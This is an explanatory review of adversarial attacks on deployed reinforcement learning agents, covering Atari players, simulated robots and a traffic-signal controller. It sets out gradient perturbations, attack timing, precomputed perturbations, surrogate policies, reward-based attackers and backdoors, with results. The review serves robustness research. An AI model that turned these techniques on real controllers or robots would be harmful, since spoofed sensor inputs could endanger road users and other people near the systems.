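# Why attacks on deployed reinforcement learning agents need no access to the reward function

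## How a reinforcement learning agent can be attacked, before and after deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a rule written by the developers turns the result into a number called the reward. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Engineers have applied the method to board games, video games, robots, self-driving cars and traffic lights.

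A small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a very different output, and agents that rely on neural networks share this weakness. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, date the first reports of attacks on such agents to early 2017, including their own. They also distinguish security from safety. Even if a driving agent has learned a policy that provably avoids collisions, someone who tampers with its sensors may still force it into one.

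Fewer people can carry out an attack if it requires access to the reward, because the reward is hard to get. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that many common robotics simulators only take in actions and return the resulting states, while the developer computes the reward elsewhere, in private code.

### The training loop

A traffic signal makes a convenient example. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, studied a controller for a four-way junction, simulated from a real one in Cologne. Every ten seconds the controller receives an observation of sixteen numbers. For each of eight lanes they give the length of the queue and the time that the vehicle at its head has waited. These figures come from radio messages sent by vehicles. The controller then picks an action,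 one of eight combinations of green lights that keep conflicting streams apart. The vehicles move, the junction reaches its next state, and the training software computes a reward:

r = (W − W′)/200 + (L − L′)/40

Here W is the total waiting time at the heads of the queues, in seconds, and L is the total number of queueing vehicles. The dash marks the same quantities ten seconds later. An action that cuts W by 100 seconds and L by 10 vehicles earns a reward of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If the queues grow after an action, the reward is negative.

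The state is where the vehicles really are, and the observation is the report the controller receives. In this set-up, the software computes rewards from the true state, so a false report changes what the controller acts on without changing how its reward is calculated.

The policy is the trained function that turns an observation into probabilities over actions, π(a | o; θ), where θ stands for the weights of the neural network. Training aims at a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

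Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for it: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. The value function is the expected return from a state if the agent keeps to its policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π]

A close relative, the action-value function Q(s, a), gives the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards.

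Saleh and colleagues trained the traffic controller for 100,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate of the value function, learned alongside it. After each batch of 1,024 steps, the algorithm compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. It then adjusts θ to make actions more likely if they turned out better than predicted and less likely if they turned out worse, while limiting how much the policy can change in one round of updates.

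Murphy treats the adjustment of θ as a process of its own, on a slower time scale than the choice of actions. In simplified form the whole loop then comes down to two lines, with A standing for the learning algorithm:

Acting: draw aₜ from π(a | oₜ; θ)

Learning: replace θ with A(θ, oₜ, aₜ, rₜ)

The reward appears only in the second.

### What is still running after deployment

In an ordinary deployment, the agent keeps acting but stops learning. The developers freeze the policy's parameters θ and install the policy, which continues to turn observations into actions. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) bases its account of the attacker on the fact that deployment uses only the policy network and no longer needs the training rewards or the value function. A city may still measure delays at the junction, but a frozen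 controller does not receive those measurements as feedback.

In many systems the critic could not run after deployment because it needs information that exists only during training. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) analyse this common design, in which the critic receives extra information about the state, in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, and credit it with contributing to several recent successes in the field. The legged robot in *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026) has a policy that uses signals available on the deployed robot and a critic that uses privileged inputs only for training. *EVOL* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a program that recommends a sequence of topics to a learner. The critic tracks a simulated learner's progress during training, and after deployment the actor produces the whole sequence without the critic or the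 simulator.

Some deployed agents still use value estimates or rewards. Agents of the Q-learning family have no separate actor, so they choose actions by computing Q(s, a) for every available action and taking the highest. They therefore still use value estimates, although rewards no longer update them. Other systems continue to learn from feedback after release. Some agents also read rewards as part of their input. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that receives a record of its recent actions and their rewards, and picks better actions as the record grows, with its weights unchanged. The paper contrasts this with the usual fixed policy, whose behaviour in use does not depend on rewards. The reward is therefore usually, but not always, absent in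 deployment, and the exceptions need separate testing.

### When the attacker acts, and on which channel

Discussions of these attacks tend to run together the time of the attack and the channel that the attacker changes.

Attacks on machine learning have standard names based on when they happen. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides them into attacks at the training stage, chiefly poisoning, and attacks at the deployment stage, chiefly evasion. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two by their effect on the agent's policy, π. Poisoning changes π itself, whereas an attack at test time leaves π unchanged and makes the agent perceive the state s′ instead of s, so that it takes the action π(s′).

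Behzadan and Munir list the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the memory of past experience and the actuators as channels for attack. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they disturb states, actions, rewards or the model. Two broader categories are enough to examine whether an attacker needs access to the reward function: inputs and the learning signal. Inputs are anything that shapes the agent's observations, including changes to its surroundings and to the effects of its actions. The learning signal is any feedback that updates the policy: rewards, human ratings, or the verdicts of an automatic checker. Rewards that an agent reads while in use also belong under the learning signal, because the agent learns from them even though its weights stay fixed.

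| | Attacker changes the inputs | Attacker changes the learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Rathbun and colleagues: a rigged simulator plants a hidden behaviour | Ma and colleagues: altered rewards in the training data teach a policy of the attacker's choice |
| In use | Saleh and colleagues: false vehicle reports mislead a traffic signal | Sasnauskas and colleagues: false rewards mislead an agent that learns from them as it acts |

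Attacks on training do not always alter rewards. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 table of attacks includes two papers that describe interfering with training through observations. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list four earlier training-time attacks on teams of agents, only one of which alters rewards.

The grid leaves out an attacker who overwrites the policy's weights directly, which is closer to an ordinary computer break-in. Backdoors don't fit the grid perfectly either. A backdoor is a behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. NIST notes that such an attack needs control of data both during training and after deployment, because someone has to show the trigger to the finished system.

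### What the attacker can read, change and compute

Rathbun and colleagues distinguish read access to the reward, the ability to observe it, from write access, the ability to alter it. The same distinction applies to observations, actions and weights, and an attacker can have either kind of access without the other. Someone who records a robot's behaviour to copy its policy has only read access. Andam and colleagues consider the opposite case, an attacker who can add disturbances to observations but cannot see them. They compare this to feeding false signals to a satellite-navigation receiver.

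One list of earlier work includes eight attacks, four on training and four on deployed agents. All eight assume that the attacker knows the rewards, and most also assume that the attacker knows the policy's weights. Researchers chose these assumptions, which don't show that the attacks would fail without knowledge of the rewards. The claim that an attacker needs no access to the reward function therefore has to rest on experiments that withheld the reward.

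A white-box attacker knows the policy's weights and a black-box attacker does not. NIST uses the terms more broadly, so that a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. Neither definition specifies what the attacker knows about rewards. Zheng and colleagues assume that their black-box attacker has no access to the training settings, the rewards, the value function or the network's internals, and they criticise an earlier black-box method for implicitly relying on the victim's training rewards.

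An attacker who lacks the target's weights can work on a surrogate policy, a stand-in for the target. This approach depends on transfer, the tendency of an input that misleads one model to mislead another trained for the same task. Andam and colleagues describe two ways to obtain a surrogate. The attacker can train one from scratch, which requires access to the training environment and some reward to train on. In their early black-box experiment, Behzadan and Munir assumed that the attacker knew the target's reward function. Alternatively, the attacker can record pairs of observations and actions and train a network to imitate them, which requires no reward. The traffic attacker uses this second method, logging the queues on its own approach to the junction and the lights that the controller shows, then training a network to predict the lights from the queues.

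The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to each input value. If the agent would take action a on the true observation o, the attacker typically looks for a disturbance δ, with no entry larger than ε in size, that minimizes the surrogate's probability of that action, π̂(a | o + δ). The attacker then adds δ to the real agent's input. Much the same calculation, using the target's own weights instead of a surrogate, misled Atari-playing agents through small changes to the screen. For the traffic signal, ε = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 correspond to 4, 10 and 20 invented vehicles per lane.

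Saleh and colleagues add the condition that the perturbation must be realizable, meaning that the attacker could make it in the real world. Many simulated attacks lack this condition. For example, a roadside transmitter can add phantom vehicles to its own approach, but it can't erase real ones or edit the reports from other roads.

### Three things called reward

The word "reward" causes trouble in this debate because it can refer to any of three quantities.

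The training reward is the developers' scoring rule, which for the junction is the formula with W and L. It may include extra terms that guide learning and that no spectator would guess. The visible outcome is what anyone watching can see, such as a fall, a crash, a lost game or a long line of cars. Zheng and colleagues' attacker never sees the training reward and instead uses an indicator that is 1 if the victim completes its task and 0 if it doesn't.

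The attacker's objective is the score that the attacker tries to raise. In that work it is the visible outcome with the sign reversed, but other objectives are possible. The traffic attacker can choose between two. The disruptive objective pushes the controller away from whichever lights it would have shown, and the selfish one raises the probability of a green light on the attacker's own road. Both are calculated from the surrogate's action probabilities, without using the reward or the waiting time. The attack in *RAT* (2024) steers an agent towards behaviour that people have chosen as the target, regardless of the effect on the agent's return.

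An attacker can do without the training reward, but one who wants to do harm will usually need some idea of what the agent is for. The outcome an attacker can see may be close to the reward. At the junction, a person with a stopwatch and a view of all four roads could estimate W and L and come close to the reward. That person still could not alter what the training software computes, and would not need to know how it weighs waiting against queue length.

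### The claim and its converse

The claim to be tested is that an attacker who can change a deployed agent's inputs can mislead it without reading or altering its reward function. In the acting line of the loop, the action depends on o and θ, so an attacker can change the action by changing o alone. The open question is whether the attacker can find a harmful change within a realistic budget. Many input changes do little damage, and knowing the reward might help the attacker pick out the ones that do a lot.

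There is good evidence for the converse, that attacks on training do need control of the learning signal. Ma and colleagues proved that, for a simple type of learner, an attacker can teach any policy by altering only the rewards, although *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) cites settings in which an attacker with a limited budget cannot succeed. But the proof that control of the rewards is sufficient leaves open whether such control is necessary. Rathbun and colleagues report that earlier backdoor methods needed both read and write access to the reward. One attack on training that works with neither would refute the converse as a general rule.

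## Atari players misled by small changes to the screen

The first evidence came from Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017). In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, they took agents that had finished learning to play Atari games and let an attacker make small changes to each image before the agent received it. Researchers already knew that such changes fool image classifiers, but it was unclear whether they would also fool agents. Unlike a classifier, which learns from a fixed set of images, an agent gathers its own examples as it plays, so two agents trained on the same game can end up relying on quite different features, and some training algorithms might have produced policies that resist attack.

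Another difficulty was that the standard attack on a classifier starts from the correct label for the picture, but nobody has written down the correct move for every frame of a game.

### An attack formula without a reward

The recipe is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, and it is easiest to follow on a linear function. Suppose a program computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … from its inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. Adding a change η moves the score by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + …. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

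η = ε · sign(w)

A neural network isn't linear, but over a small range it behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient in the place of w. The gradient, written ∇ₓ, lists how fast a quantity changes as each input value rises. For a classifier the quantity is the loss, J = −log p(y | x; θ), where y is the correct label. The loss is near zero when the network is confident of the right answer and grows as that confidence falls. Training adjusts θ to make J small. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to make J large, in a single step:

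η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Huang and colleagues filled the gap with the policy's own favourite. If a* is the action to which the policy gives the highest probability in the current frame, the loss becomes

J = −log π(a* | x; θ)

and the step is the same as before. To compute it, the attacker needs the frame, the policy's weights and a choice of ε, but no reward and no return. The reward did shape θ during training, of course, and the attacker profits from that at second hand, because a good policy's ranking of its actions reflects what paid off.

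Attacking an agent trained with DQN (deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning) takes one extra step. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change which action that is, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For the attack calculation only, Huang and colleagues turned the Q-values into probabilities with softmax, which divides e^Q(s,a) by the sum of the same term over all actions. The value estimates the attacker reads here are the ones the deployed agent uses to act.

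For example, a policy with two inputs might move up when the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1 is positive and down otherwise. At (0.50, 0.33) the score is 1.00 − 0.99 + 0.10 = 0.11, so the policy moves up. The score rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so an attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.03 subtracts 0.03 from x₁ and adds 0.03 to x₂. At (0.47, 0.36) the score is 0.94 − 1.08 + 0.10 = −0.04, and the policy moves down.

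Calculating the step from the loss J gives the same answer. Suppose the score z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for moving up. That probability starts at 0.53, and the gradient of J is (−0.95, 1.42). The gradient's signs are (−1, +1), so the step is (−0.03, +0.03), which lowers the probability of moving up to 0.49.

In this example the score moved by 0.15, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.03 × (2 + 3). Images are easy targets because they have many pixels, which makes this sum large. An Atari agent typically receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If every weight had a size of only 0.01, a change of 0.001 in the right direction at every pixel would move the score by 0.28. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move it by about 0.002.

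*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared FGSM with random noise on Pong, a table-tennis video game. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference to the agent, but FGSM defeated it with ε = 0.001.

### Why the policy has to be good

Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy's top-ranked action is a good one, since only then does it make sense to use that action in place of the correct label. If the action is a bad one, pushing the policy towards a different action may help it.

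In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found this case in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Their DQN agent learned the game well, reaching a best average reward of 273. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind the traffic controller, reached only 123. Over a range of budgets up to 0.05, FGSM cut the good agent's score to 79% of normal, while the weak agent scored 128% of normal under the same attack. Mohan and colleagues don't count this as robustness, because the perturbations acted as noise that happened to improve a bad policy.

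The attack can also fail because the agent's action doesn't change. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) applied Huang's version of FGSM to agents that direct troops in the strategy game StarCraft II. In most of their tests, even small perturbations sharply reduced reward. One agent, which had learned its scenario poorly, barely reacted even when ε exceeded 0.1. It had been trained with a different algorithm, A3C. To check whether the algorithm was responsible, they trained another agent with the algorithm that had produced a strong one, but stopped at the poor agent's level of reward. This agent resisted the attack in much the same way.

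To find out why, they sampled 10,000 random points within the perturbation budget around one observation. Each of the two weak networks gave nearly the same output at most of these points, so a small change to the observation in any direction leaves the action the same.

Neither result offers much comfort to a developer. A policy bad enough to be immune is one that nobody would want to deploy.

### Four games and three training algorithms

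Huang and colleagues trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders using DQN, A3C and TRPO. A3C and TRPO learn action probabilities directly. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that came within 80% of the maximum score, which ensured that the assumption of a competent policy held. They averaged each reported score over ten games.

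They also varied what counts as a small change. The ε defined so far limits the change to each pixel separately, which is called an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ₂ limit restricts the overall length of the perturbation, treated as a vector, and an ℓ₁ limit restricts the sum of all the changes. To keep the three comparable, they set each limit to the size of a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε. Under the ℓ₁ limit with ε = 0.001, the changes can total 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the attacker can turn about 28 pixels from black to white if the rest stay the same.

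Every tested combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the score by at least half. DQN policies were generally the most vulnerable, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

For a given ε, the ℓ₁ attack did the most damage. In one Pong frame, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), altering one pixel out of 7,056 cut the reward by more than half on Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, for agents trained with four different algorithms.

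A change of 0.001 is smaller than the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which stores 256 levels about 0.004 apart. Huang and colleagues note that their altered frames become identical to the originals when converted to that format, so no human observer could notice the attack. But an attacker could not easily make such a small change by altering the picture on a screen. The attacker in this experiment has considerable write access, though not to the reward, and alters the numbers that enter the network after the software has shrunk the frame and removed its colour.

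### When the attacker lacks the policy's weights

All of this assumes an attacker who can read the policy's weights. Huang and colleagues also tested two black-box versions, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate policy and relies on it to work against the target too. In one, the attacker knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, but not the random starting weights. In the other, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm or its settings either, so the surrogate is trained with a different algorithm.

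The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the target. Surrogates trained with the same algorithm worked less well than the target's own weights, and surrogates trained with another algorithm worked worse still. In most games, though, even the least informed attacker lowered the score significantly, especially when larger changes to the screen were allowed. Under the ℓ₁ limit, switching to a surrogate trained with another algorithm hardly weakened the attack in most cases. Wu and colleagues cite later work that also found significant transfer between algorithms.

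Both versions give the attacker access to the training environment. An Atari simulator returns the score along with the frames, so an attacker who trains a surrogate there uses the reward, even though the perturbation formula doesn't contain it. The score is hardly secret, since the training reward in these games is nearly the same as the visible outcome.

The black-box results don't show whether an attacker who never sees a reward could do as well. Testing that requires attacks that don't use the training environment. The white-box results are clearer evidence that attacks need no access to the reward function, because the attacker needs only the agent's weights and the frame.

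Nine years later the assumption is still common. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box attacker as one who cannot see the target policy but can interact with the undisturbed environment and train a substitute there. The paper says earlier work has used this set-up widely.

### Choosing the moment to attack

Altering every frame is wasteful and gives a defender more chances to notice. In Pong, the paddle's movements make no difference while the ball is at the far end of the screen. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) set out to attack only in frames where the agent's action matters.

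They first wrote the problem in terms of reward: choose a limited number of frames, and a perturbation for each, so that the agent's expected return is as low as possible. For a game of L frames there are 2ᴸ ways to choose when to attack, far too many to search. Their shortcut dispenses with the return and looks at how strongly the policy prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

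The attacker alters the screen only when c(s), the difference between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities, reaches a threshold β. Suppose a Pong agent gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to moving up, staying put and moving down. Then c(s) is 0.87, a sign that the ball is close and the choice of move matters. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c(s) is only 0.03, and the attacker waits. For DQN agents, a softmax function converts Q-values to probabilities.

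After picking a frame, Lin and colleagues replaced FGSM with a slower optimisation method that searches for a small perturbation leading to a particular action. They aimed for the action that the policy ranked lowest. FGSM doesn't do this, and in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) criticised Huang's loss because making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely. In the example above, FGSM might make the agent stay put when moving down would certainly have lost it the point. Pattanaik and colleagues proposed raising the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value instead. They too had to assume a well-trained agent, whose Q-values are close to correct.

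Lin and colleagues tested their timing rule on DQN and A3C agents in five games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the frames did as much damage as attacking all of them. The A3C agents resisted the attacks better than the DQN agents in most of the games, though not in Pong. Since A3C generally plays these games better, Lin and colleagues suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. Dabholkar and colleagues later found the opposite. But Lin's comparison mixes skill with the choice of algorithm, while Dabholkar's half-trained agent differed from the strong one only in its amount of training. *Minimalistic Attacks* found no simple relationship between skill and robustness, since high scores without an attack did not guarantee robustness under one.

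Kos and Song instead used the critic to time their attack, altering frames only when the value function exceeded a threshold, a sign that the agent was about to score. This altered about 120 frames per game and was much more effective than altering every tenth frame, which changed about 125. An attacker can use either this rule or Lin's without the reward, but Lin's requires less access because it uses only the policy's action preferences, not a critic.

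In the same paper, Lin and colleagues describe a second attack, which ignores the score and lures the agent into a situation the attacker has chosen. A video-prediction network, trained without any information from the agent, forecasts the screen after a given series of moves. A planning program samples 2,000 series, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target image, and refines them over several rounds. The attacker then perturbs the current frame so that the agent makes the first planned move, and plans again from the result. For targets fewer than 40 steps ahead, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate.

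### Perturbations prepared in advance

An attacker also has to keep up with the game, and Atari games run at 60 frames per second, or about 17 milliseconds per frame. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) found most earlier attacks impractical under this limit, including optimisation methods like Lin's, which are too slow.

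FGSM is fast enough, at one to two milliseconds, but it computes its perturbation from the agent's whole input, a stack of the last four frames. By then the three older frames are already in the agent's memory, so the attacker would have to rewrite them there. Tekgul and colleagues point out that an attacker with that much control wouldn't need a subtle perturbation.

Kos and Song had already found that the attack worked just as well when they computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it in between. Tekgul and colleagues prepared a single perturbation that works on almost any frame. The attacker watches the agent for one game, records its inputs, and copies its network. As in Lin's attack, the calculation uses only the frames in which the agent strongly prefers some actions to others. The program goes through these frames one by one. Whenever the current perturbation doesn't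 change the agent's action, the program adds the smallest extra change that would, then trims the result to stay within ε. It stops when the perturbation changes the action on 95% of the recorded inputs.

On Pong, this preparation took 11 to 42 seconds, depending on the agent. A stricter version, which adds the same pattern to every frame, took one to two minutes. During the game, the attacker only has to add the stored pattern to each new frame, which takes 0.027 milliseconds.

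Tekgul and colleagues tested agents trained with three algorithms on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, a game of crossing a busy road. FGSM, which relies on unrealistic access to memory, was the strongest attack. The main perturbation prepared in advance came second in almost every test, and cut the score by more than half in all of them once ε reached 0.004. At ε = 0.01, every attack completely destroyed the performance of every agent except the one trained on Freeway with proximal policy optimisation. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect.

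These attacks also need no reward, but they need the agent's internals. For two of the three algorithms, the attacker worked from a copy of the critic, and a deployed product might not include a critic to copy. Tekgul and colleagues added their perturbations to frames that the agent's software had already resized and turned grey, so their attacker, like Huang's, did not change the screen itself.

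### How the early results have held up

The basic finding has been easy to reproduce. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), a standard DQN agent wins Pong by the maximum 21 points without an attack, but loses by 21 when the attacker can change each pixel by 1/255, a single level of brightness. On Bank Heist, the agent's score drops from 1,317 to 22. The attack is projected gradient descent, which takes several small gradient steps where FGSM takes one.

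Training can reduce this weakness. In the same experiments, agents trained to withstand such perturbations still won Pong by 21 points under attack, and the attacks did not lower the best agent's score on Bank Heist. Earlier, Kos and Song had continued training their Pong agent under attack, and it became resistant to FGSM, even with larger perturbations than those used in training.

When Tekgul and colleagues raised ε to 0.05 or more, a leading robust training method lost much of its effect, and on Pong their prepared perturbations again destroyed the agent's performance. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Korkmaz in which robustly trained Atari agents remained vulnerable to perturbations in directions that do not depend on the particular policy.

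The damage an attack does also varies by task. In tests by Mohan and colleagues, the attacks that hurt the good Lunar Lander agents hardly affected agents trained to drive on a simulated highway. Under FGSM, the highway agents kept at least 97% of their normal score.

Newer kinds of agent are harder to mislead one frame at a time. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, which acts on a running internal summary of everything it has seen, whereas the older players saw only the last four frames. A brief disturbance is diluted in that summary. A fixed perturbation of Tekgul's type only lowered the Pong score from 21 to 18, even with a budget of 24/255, over nine times the 0.01 that had been enough against nearly all of Tekgul's ordinary Atari agents.

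Wang and colleagues reduced it to 3. They first collected 600 perturbations that lowered the critic's estimate of future reward and extracted 32 common patterns from them. During the game they searched only for combinations of those patterns, and made the combination change smoothly from frame to frame so that its effect could build up. The attacker needs access to the critic and the policy, but not to the true reward. DreamerV3 also contains a network that predicts its next reward, and on a simulated walking task Wang and colleagues tried using that network to guide the attack instead of the critic. This reduced the agent's score by only 5%, compared with 26% when they used the critic.

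## Simulated robots and what knowing the reward adds

The gradient attacks on Atari players push an agent away from the action it prefers, but this may not hurt it much. A walking robot that places a foot badly often recovers on the next step, while a smaller error at the wrong moment can tip it over. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call an attack myopic if it only tries to disrupt the current action. A stronger attacker may let the agent take a few good actions if they bring it closer to a trap.

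Doing the most harm is therefore a different problem from misleading the agent. The attacker has to know which actions harm the agent most over the whole episode, and researchers usually measure that harm as lost reward.

A theorem by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, connects the two problems, but only in one direction. Let D be the biggest change in the agent's action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then, for the worst possible attack:

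largest loss of value ≤ α · D, with α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · Rₘₐₓ

Here Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward, in absolute value, that the agent can receive in one step. If no perturbation changes the agent's behaviour, D is 0 and the agent loses no reward. But a large D doesn't guarantee a large loss. An attacker could make a robot pass every obstacle on the left instead of the right, which changes its actions completely but may not reduce its reward.

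The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times Rₘₐₓ, but two returns cannot differ by more than 200 times Rₘₐₓ. The bound on the damage is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.01.

### The worst attacker's decision problem

A lemma in the same 2020 paper describes the worst-case attacker exactly. It assumes the agent's policy π is fixed, as it usually is after deployment. At each step the attacker sees the true state s and picks a false observation ŝ from B(s), the set of observations within the perturbation budget. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment transitions from s.

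From the attacker's side, the agent is just another part of the environment. The attacker's action is the choice of ŝ, and the next state s′ follows with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Whenever the agent receives a reward r, the attacker receives −r. A large penalty rules out any ŝ outside the budget. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the lemma states that its best policy is the attack that leaves the agent with the lowest possible expected return. Under that attack, the agent's value satisfies

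V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

A myopic attack ignores the last term, γV(s′). Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for every step along a road. A false reading can make it stop, for a reward of 0, or drift to the edge of a ditch, for a reward of 0.9. At the edge, another false reading sends it into the ditch, for a reward of −10. A myopic attacker makes the robot stop, because 0 is less than 0.9. Over two steps with γ = 0.99, stopping twice gives the robot a discounted total of 0, while drifting and then falling gives it 0.9 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.

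The reward r appears in this equation, so an attacker who wants the true minimum needs r or a good substitute for it. Read access is enough, because the calculation doesn't change the reward. The attacker doesn't need the policy's weights and can find a good attack by trial and error, feeding the agent false observations and recording what happens.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) first tested a trained attack on a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The attacker could make the agent believe it was one square away from its true position. The agent easily reached the target without an attack, but repeatedly ran into a trap when attacked. It looked up its actions in a table instead of using a neural network, so neural networks are not the only source of the weakness.

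### Five attacks on four robots

The standard test for these attacks is a set of robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. Each robot earns reward mainly for moving forward. Its policy receives between 11 and 111 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and sets the forces at the joints. Huang's attack works only on policies that choose from a list of separate actions, so it doesn't apply to these robots.

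Random noise is the simplest attack, and it needs neither the weights nor the rewards.

MaxDiff requires the agent's weights but not its rewards. It searches for the false observation that changes the agent's action the most. The search can't start with a plain gradient step from the true observation, because the change in action is zero there and so is its gradient. The attacker therefore adds random noise first, then follows the gradient to increase the change.

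Robust Sarsa needs both the rewards and the policy's weights. The attacker records the agent's states, actions and rewards and fits an action-value function Q to them. A penalty keeps Q from changing sharply when an action changes slightly, since sharp changes would give the attacker poor search directions. The attacker then uses the policy's weights to search for the altered observation ŝ whose resulting action has the lowest Q in the true state.

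SA-RL, the method from the 2021 paper, applies the lemma directly. It requires the agent's rewards but not the agent's weights. A second neural network receives the true state and proposes a perturbation, which the software clips to the allowed size. This network is trained with the negative of the agent's reward as its own reward.

PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues, also follows the lemma but uses both the weights and the rewards. One component learns from the negative of the robot's reward which next action would most reduce its long-run reward. Another uses the policy's weights to compute a perturbation that brings the robot's action as close as possible to that target. The first component's task is much smaller because it chooses among actions rather than among all possible observations.

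Sun and colleagues report the following average rewards over 50 episodes:

| Attack | Needs weights | Needs rewards | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | no | no | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| MaxDiff | yes | no | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | yes | yes | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
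| SA-RL | no | yes | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | yes | yes | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The budget ε, applied to rescaled sensor readings, was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. The negative scores come from robots that ran backwards. Robust Sarsa could bring HalfCheetah and Ant almost to a standstill, but only the two attacks that planned ahead made them run backwards.

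### How much of the damage depends on the reward

MaxDiff, which doesn't use the reward function, cut Hopper's reward by 1,757. SA-RL cut it by 2,531, so MaxDiff did 69% as much damage as SA-RL. The figure was 47% for Walker, 68% for HalfCheetah and 60% for Ant.

The whole gap can't be credited to the reward, because MaxDiff's attacker can also read the agent's weights and SA-RL's can't. Robust Sarsa is a cleaner comparison because, like MaxDiff, it uses the weights and looks for the best perturbation one step at a time. MaxDiff did 51% to 80% as much damage as Robust Sarsa. Even this comparison somewhat favours the attacks that use rewards, because Zhang and colleagues tried many settings for Robust Sarsa and SA-RL in 2021 and reported the most harmful result. Sun and colleagues give the same figures for the standard robots.

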